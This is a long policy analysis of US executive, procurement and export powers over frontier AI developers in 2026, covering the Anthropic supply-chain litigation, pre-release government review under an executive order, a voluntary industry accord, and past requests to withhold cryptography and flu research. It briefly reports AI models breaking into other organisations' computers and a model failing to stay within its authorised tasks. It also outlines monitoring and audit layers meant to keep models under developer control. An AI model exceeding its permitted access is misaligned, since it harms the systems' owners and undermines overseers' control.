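The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. For example, he could bar an American developer from selling model access to a named Chinese company. The Act would not let him stop the developer from serving an American customer in a deal with no foreign interest.

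IEEPA also contains an exemption important to AI, which bars the president from using the act to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. The exemption does not cover exports already controlled under certain other provisions, or disclosures that break the espionage laws.

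The proof in the test case would be informational material, so sanctions would be a weak basis for stopping the researcher from sending it abroad. Access to the model is harder to classify. The model's answers are text, but they don't exist until a customer asks for them, and the Treasury's sanctions rules generally do not extend the exemption for informational material to works unfinished at the time of the transaction. But two federal judges relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, a service whose users continually create new material. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June 2026 export order also raised the exemption, but it ended without a ruling.

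The government has used IEEPA to regulate large AI models, mainly by controlling investment. Under Treasury rules in force since January 2025, Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop models above set computing thresholds. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Neither measure would require an American laboratory to keep its findings secret.

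The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology, which rest on IEEPA and a 2019 executive order, mostly concern technology coming into the United States. Officials can ban a transaction, or attach conditions to it, if the technology comes from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, and poses an undue risk. In 2024 they used the rules to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. They could plausibly do the same to a Chinese chatbot. The rules are poorly suited to restricting an American developer that wants to sell its own model or publish a paper. No known decision under them concerns a frontier model.

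### The contract terms behind the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal military platform. The Pentagon proposed a clause that would let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

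Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, so a lawful use could still go much too far. Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. The America First Policy Institute defends his position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

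Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. Amodei publicly refused the day before. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, and his department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

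### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts. In California it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

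Lin held that the statute is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier arguing openly over contract terms isn't a saboteur. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin set aside the designation made under this statute and granted a permanent injunction.

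Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing military purchasing during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

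The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that a developer manipulates a model by training restrictions into it, whatever the developer's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to act as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He pointed to government tasks that Claude had refused. Lin had described a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

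Both courts could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk, because the statutes differ. They disagree more directly about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the majority in Washington found that he excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Lin had stronger evidence of punishment, since she was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the boycott. The narrower exclusion is easier to defend, because the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and had a real disagreement with Anthropic.

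Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", however, the Pentagon could make a similar case against any major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, also criticised the ruling's breadth in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

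Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors must keep Claude out of the defence work that the surviving designation covers.

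### Pressure on a company

Neither designation made anything about Claude secret. Anthropic could still sell its models to the public, publish research and criticise the Pentagon. Hegseth also wanted Anthropic to remove limits on what its model could do for the Pentagon, which is the reverse of a government restriction on AI. An "any lawful use" clause gives the customer more freedom to use the model it buys but no control over what the supplier publishes.

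Observers still count procurement as leverage because exclusion can be so costly. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over these losses, and it based the figures on the wider boycott that Lin struck down. But more than 100 business customers had already contacted the company with doubts about working with it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the Washington ruling could let the government use the 2018 Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

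A laboratory that has watched this happen may take an official's request to withhold a paper more seriously. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Emil Michael promises to use a range of executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. But refusing to withhold a proof does not change how any product the Pentagon buys works, so blacklisting the laboratory for it would be hard to justify even under the Washington court's broad reading. Officials who punished the laboratory for publishing would also face the free speech limits on informal coercion.

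There is no public evidence that a developer has withheld a finding for fear of losing government contracts, though a company that did so would have little reason to admit it. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms while facing both threats, which suggests that the government's leverage has limits. The government also needs the models. Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, weeks after Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

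| Power | Object reached | Documented use on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Supply of models and services; information that developers hold | Reporting duty from 2023 to January 2025; threat to compel supply in February 2026, not carried out |
| IEEPA | Transactions with a foreign interest, except in informational materials | Limits on American investment in Chinese developers since January 2025 |
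| Technology-supply-chain rules | Products and services from foreign adversaries' suppliers | None known |
| Procurement law | A supplier's place in government systems and contracts | Two designations of Anthropic in March 2026; one set aside in August, the other upheld in September |

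## Government review of models before release

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after the model went on sale. Officials who test a model before its release can object before customers depend on it. American officials have tested models this way since 2024, by agreement with the companies. In June 2026 President Trump added a second scheme, in which the NSA uses a secret threshold to select the models the government most wants to see early.

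### CAISI and its testing agreements

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. It could test a model and share its findings with the company, but it had no power to delay a launch. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and continued the testing. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the department still had its agreement with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

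For a while the government published some of the results. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American models.

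The reports stopped in 2026, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could now soften or bury the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money.

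### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order gives the government 30 days with each model. In May, Trump had rejected a draft that gave it 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

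Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest ones. A model that passes a certain threshold on the measure becomes a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber ability counts, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new reviews to build on evaluations CAISI already performs (*Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

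The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording most naturally refers to setting the threshold. It is less clear whether the director also rules on each model or officials only compare the model's score with the threshold.

Developers can't check for themselves whether a model is covered. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says companies that build models with strong cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its own model's result without seeing the test.

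If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it, with protections for the company's confidential information. This access can start up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. For example, if a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, government testers could start on 1 September, two months before the public release.

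The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The order doesn't define "trusted partners", but early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Under a separate provision, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the partners need not all be large technology companies.

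Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, because another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and it did so ten days later. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sue if officials asked for 40 days instead of 30.

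The review covers models but not research papers. In the earlier test case, the laboratory could submit its model to the government and publish its proof against the cipher the next day. If the NSA's testers obtained the same proof from the model during their 30 days, they could classify only their own report on it.

### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A day later, three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it,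 according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which reports that only companies taking part would get the details.

Accounts differ on who had read the framework by then. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the visitors that day as reviewing the current draft, which is hard to reconcile with the framework being finished. Perhaps the companies had seen an early version but not the final one. The invited companies, at least, had a briefing by that evening.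 *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers state-of-the-art closed models and excludes open ones. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays the same leak, adds that the developer's own employees would face limits on using the model during the 30 days. If so, the review would hinder developers in the last weeks before a launch, when they need to find and fix problems.

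Leaving out open models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the review. Review before release would be most valuable for an open model, because its developer can't withdraw it afterward. Officials may have left these models out to limit the scheme to the few companies with the strongest systems. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software.

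Constantin reports that only the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although The Blaze describes the whole framework that way. Constantin's account fits the text of the order, which applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. The White House seems simply to have chosen not to publish the framework. A company that leaked it might break a promise of confidentiality, but it would break the rules on classified information only if the document contained such information.

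Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the document was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No later release is known.

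### The dispute over secrecy

Most of the framework's critics don't object to the government testing models early. De Mooy calls pre-release security review reasonable in principle and accepts that some technical details should stay secret. She wants the government to publish the threshold and keep the tests classified, as it has long done with encryption.

Officials applying the export rules for encryption published key lengths above which a product was controlled. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a longer key is generally harder to guess. A company could check its product against the published length to see whether the rules applied, without learning which codes the NSA could break or how. De Mooy wants something similar for AI, such as a public list of the automated hacking abilities that would trigger a review.

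The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses a key's length before the product exists, whereas a developer has to test a model to discover its hacking ability, and two teams can get different results from the same model. A threshold based on training computation, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would be easier to apply. But De Mooy points out that later training can change what a model does without using much computation, so she would use such a threshold only as a first screen.

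She also proposes rules for the review itself. After a fixed maximum period, the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to restrict it for longer and gave their reasons. Developers would get a written explanation and could appeal to another part of the government. These rules would not reveal the NSA's testing methods to foreign intelligence services.

Other critics worry about competition. In September, more than 25 organisations of the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan reports that they argued secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays a warning that officials may be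 quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor reports a concern from industry that secrecy could also weaken the review, because firms that missed the briefing may decline to take part in something they know so little about.

Officials could also favour political allies when choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives a hypothetical example in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the think tank is right that outsiders would struggle to detect it without published criteria or a published list of partners.

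The White House didn't answer when Semafor asked for its reasons, so the public defence of secrecy comes from outside the government. A Semafor columnist argues that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for both cyber attack and defence. Suppose a new model can find flaws in a common make of router. With a month's notice, the NSA could help protect American networks or exploit the same flaws in foreign ones. It would lose much of that advantage if it announced what the model could do. This reading is compatible with the order's aims, because the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

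The same columnist concedes that secret tests do little for public confidence and notes that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But he argues that no one can yet certify a model as safe, so there is no real safety test to hide. This is a fair reason not to expect too much from the review, but it also weakens the case for keeping the framework secret, because publishing the document would do little harm if it contains little of technical value.

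The intelligence argument is strongest for keeping secret the test questions, the scores and the flaws that testers find. It also gives some support to keeping the threshold secret, because a developer that knew the exact number could tune a model to score just below it. It gives very little support to hiding the time limits, the officials responsible or the rules for choosing partners, and the critics have a much stronger case on those points.

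### Who decided each release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first major model to go through the new practice, more than a month before the framework was finished. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of trusted partners. The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the launch "at their request". Chief executive Sam Altman called this bad news in a post and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

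OpenAI's own words document the government's request and show that it changed the company's plans. Most claims about official pressure lack evidence of such an effect. The request was weaker than an order, and OpenAI had some reason to cooperate because the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models two weeks earlier.

It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. CNBC reported in July that officials were choosing who got access. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August, with no published selection criteria. The White House denied that it approves releases. This denial and the reported green light can both be accurate in a narrow sense. If officials ask a company to wait and later say they have no further objection, they have not legally approved anything, even though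 the company waited for their answer.

The GPT-5.6 delay also doesn't match the procedure in the executive order. Under the order, the government gets access to a model before trusted partners do, and there is no provision for a delay between partner access and public launch. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and officials had asked the company to hold back the public launch.

OpenAI made more of the decisions itself for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical, a level of cyber risk defined in the company's own safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI cited company policy as its reason for restricting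 the cyber tools. That policy is enough to explain the restriction, although a government review could also have taken place.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Laboratories also limit access for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Without a statement from Google or an official, the restriction is weak evidence of government control like that in the GPT-5.6 case.

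The evidence suggests that OpenAI, rather than the government, decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised tasks. This would give any developer a reason to delay a product, and it concerns the model's behaviour more than its hacking ability.

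### Whether the review is licensing in fact

The Center for American Progress argues that these practices together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with very different politics, likewise told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) more cautiously described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

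A licence normally involves a duty to get permission, criteria for granting it, a power to refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without it.

| Element | In the executive order | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to get permission | Absent; taking part is voluntary | Partly present, as pressure |
| Criteria | A secret threshold for coverage, but no standard for passing | None known |
| Power to refuse | Absent | Partly present; OpenAI delayed a launch on request |
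| Penalty | Absent | Possible through other laws, on disputed legal grounds |

Developers face real pressure to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) already described the framework in June as voluntary with mandatory implications. After the export order, no large developer could assume that the government would leave it alone if it declined a request. Still, a company could take part for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the NSA's help finding weaknesses or hoping to sell to the government. De Mooy suggests that officials could also encourage participation by letting companies advertise that a model had completed the review.

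The claim is weakest on criteria. The Center for American Progress writes that the president determines the standards that models must meet, but there is no public evidence of a standard that a model must meet to be released. As far as anyone outside the government knows, the secret threshold is only the score at which a model qualifies for review, and what happens after that is apparently negotiated. A developer may find this worse than a licence with strict standards, because it would have no standard to design its model around.

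The best evidence that the government can refuse a release is the 13-day delay of GPT-5.6, which ended when officials stopped objecting. Nobody knows what they would have done if OpenAI had launched anyway, and there is no documented case of a company completing the review and accepting a permanent ban.

The centre calls the June export order a stark contradiction of the promise not to create mandatory licensing. This criticism is politically fair, because a company reading the promise on 2 June would hardly have expected the order ten days later. But the order did not break the terms of section 3(c), because Commerce relied on separate export laws.

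Anthropic's position with Fable 5 was also less secure than that of an ordinary licence holder, which has a decision it can rely on and usually a right to some explanation before officials take the licence away. Anthropic had neither, although the government had tested the model's safeguards before the launch. The practice is better described as an informal power to delay, backed by the threat of export controls. It can affect a company much as licensing would, but it gives the company fewer protections.

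Several proposals would give the government a clearer power to restrict models but limit its use. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council also wants legislation, so that the rules bind the next administration as well as this one. Such a law might formally resemble licensing more than the present system does, but a developer would know who could stop its model, for how long and on what grounds, and could challenge the decision.

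Congress has not settled on a law for reviewing models before release. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 as an attempt to fill the gap with transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. The Center for American Progress mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the same problems. In the meantime, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow up to 30 days for early government access.

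### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term the president prefers for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Several of the companies' models had recently broken into other organisations' computers, and the accord is mainly about keeping models under their developers' control.

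Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes commitments to four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, checking among other things that they do not hack into systems. An internal team verifies that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. Outside auditors then examine the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure managers act on them. As described, the commitments don't require a company to keep a capability secret or to show the government a model before release. The auditors report to the company, so the public may learn little from them.

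The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reports that the administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply.

Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael show a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. Toh's claim is an inference from the officials' jobs. Baker Botts describes a less secretive task for the force, which is to consider how existing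 liability laws could hold AI companies accountable.

On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies and agreed on the first deadlines, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The accord is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

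The meeting took place a day after the government's warning about cryptography. Officials and companies repeated there that the recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The deadlines they announced did not concern what the companies could publish about the discoveries.

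## Requests to withhold research, from 1970s cryptography to the NSA in 2026

OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because officials asked it to. Officials can also ask a company to withhold a discovery or stop looking for more. In December 2026, the New York Times and the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research into breaking codes. American officials had made similar requests about cryptography in the 1970s and bird flu in 2011, and the outcomes of those requests are much better documented.

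### What makes it a request

An official's request to withhold a proof creates no legal duty, so a laboratory that publishes anyway has not broken the law by ignoring it. But refusing an order is itself an offence. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, even if it disagreed with the reasons.

An order normally cites a statute and a penalty, and the recipient can appeal or sue. A recipient who agrees to a request has no order to challenge, but can end the restriction by deciding to publish.

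In practice, the difference between a request and an order can be small, because the official who asks often has other powers, or has colleagues who do. The NSA can't impose an export licence on a company or ban a paper, but it can ask the Patent Office for a secrecy order, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. It also buys AI services. A company that refuses a request may wonder how that will affect its next dealings with the government, even if nobody has threatened it. An explicit threat could turn the request into unlawful coercion under the First Amendment, so a careful official has good reason not to make one.

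A request to a company can also bind the people who work there. In the test case, the NSA might phone the laboratory and ask it to withhold the proof against the cipher. The researcher could ignore that request. But if her employer agrees to it and tells her to keep the proof secret, her employment contract probably obliges her to obey, and she could lose her job if she doesn't. The restriction then rests on private law, and there is no government document for a court or a journalist to find.

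### The cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

Until the mid-1970s the NSA had little competition in American cryptography. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. They planned to present some of this work at a Cornell University symposium in October 1977.

In July, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional body behind the symposium, warning that publishing such papers could break weapons export rules. He didn't mention an employer, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative.

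Meyer's letter changed what people did, even though it was not an order and, according to the NSA, not even an official request. While lawyers looked into the matter, MIT delayed mailing its paper on RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods in the world. At Cornell, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his graduate students' work himself so that they wouldn't carry the legal risk.

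The government then tried to compel secrecy. In April 1978 the Patent Office, acting for the NSA, put secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had developed with their own money. Davida's university protested publicly, and Nicolai took his case to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, conceded that the order against Davida had been a mistake.

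Inman turned to persuasion. He gave *Science* an interview, unusual for a head of the NSA, and argued in a 1979 speech that open work on codes could damage national security. The agency was interested in a law that would let it restrict private papers. At its suggestion, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group, which in February 1981 recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors could send the NSA their manuscripts before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would review disagreements, but authors who still disagreed could publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would harm research without protecting much.

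Some researchers submitted papers for review, and the NSA objected to few of them. One exception came in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper on cipher design by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. But a copy that had gone out for peer review then reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner who was not part of the arrangement, and he posted it on the internet.

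Funding also caused friction. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of a project he had proposed to the civilian National Science Foundation. He objected because the government might be able to classify work the NSA had paid for. A company that agrees today to put its cryptography research in a small team working closely with the NSA has a similar reason to read the terms carefully.

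### The bird flu papers, 2011 and 2012

The virologists faced a far more open request. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

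On 20 December 2011 the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, had recommended that the journals publish the general findings of both papers but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and the government passed on its advice as a request. Classification would have been awkward by then, because the experiments were finished, one of the laboratories was abroad, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

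The journals delayed publication. Their editors were willing to consider redacting the papers if the government found a way to get the full versions to scientists who needed them, but officials never produced a workable one. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions had made some of the dangers look smaller. Fouchier's text now made clear, for instance, that ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

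Unlike the American journals, Fouchier also faced a legal requirement. The Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence before he could send the revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April.

The bird flu request delayed publication by about six months. Unlike a request made in a private phone call, it was open to argument. The board gave its reasons, the researchers could answer them, and six board members are on record as unconvinced to the end.

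Successful requests are the most likely to be missing from the record, so these cases don't show that requests usually fail. Historians learned of the known cases because somebody complained, leaked or published. If a researcher in 1983 quietly dropped a paper after a polite letter from the NSA, the paper isn't in the literature and the letter may not be in any archive.

### November 2026: one company restricts, another publishes

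The events of late 2026 began on 12 November, when OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers there not to use AI on mathematics that could break encryption, according to *Může AI roztavit internet?* in CzechCrunch. The Information reviewed his message. *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* in Free Press Journal, which relays The Information's report, quotes Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

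Chen compared the danger with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of the web. Researchers had found the flaws with help from AI models, and one team used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Emergency fixes came out on 21 October, and some organisations took their sites offline as attacks surged.

His instruction let some of the work continue on a "need to know" basis, but staff could no longer ask the models about cryptography or use them for their own exploratory projects. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the message. Neither account of it mentions a government request, and the risk Chen described is enough to explain the instruction.

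According to CzechCrunch, Anthropic sent drafts of several of its papers on lattice-based encryption to outside cryptographers on 16 November and informed the US government before publication. The news got out almost at once, and NPR traces its spread to a workshop at MIT that week. The satirical newsletter therandomarchivist reports in *So Much for the Special Character* that the workshop's organisers renamed a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", though that detail may be embellished.

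About twenty cryptographers then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its website promised a statement but explained very little. By Sunday 29 November a rumour was circulating that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the common version of RSA that uses a 2,048-bit key. Elon Musk said he had heard the same from several people. A short period of confidentiality, meant to give experts time to check some theoretical papers on a different subject, had helped cause this worldwide scare.

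Anthropic published four papers the next day, the longest of which was 283 pages. The main result, a theoretical attack that would take far too much computation to carry out, lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family of mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic said it was publishing so that others could test the work and use it to guide stronger standards, according to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

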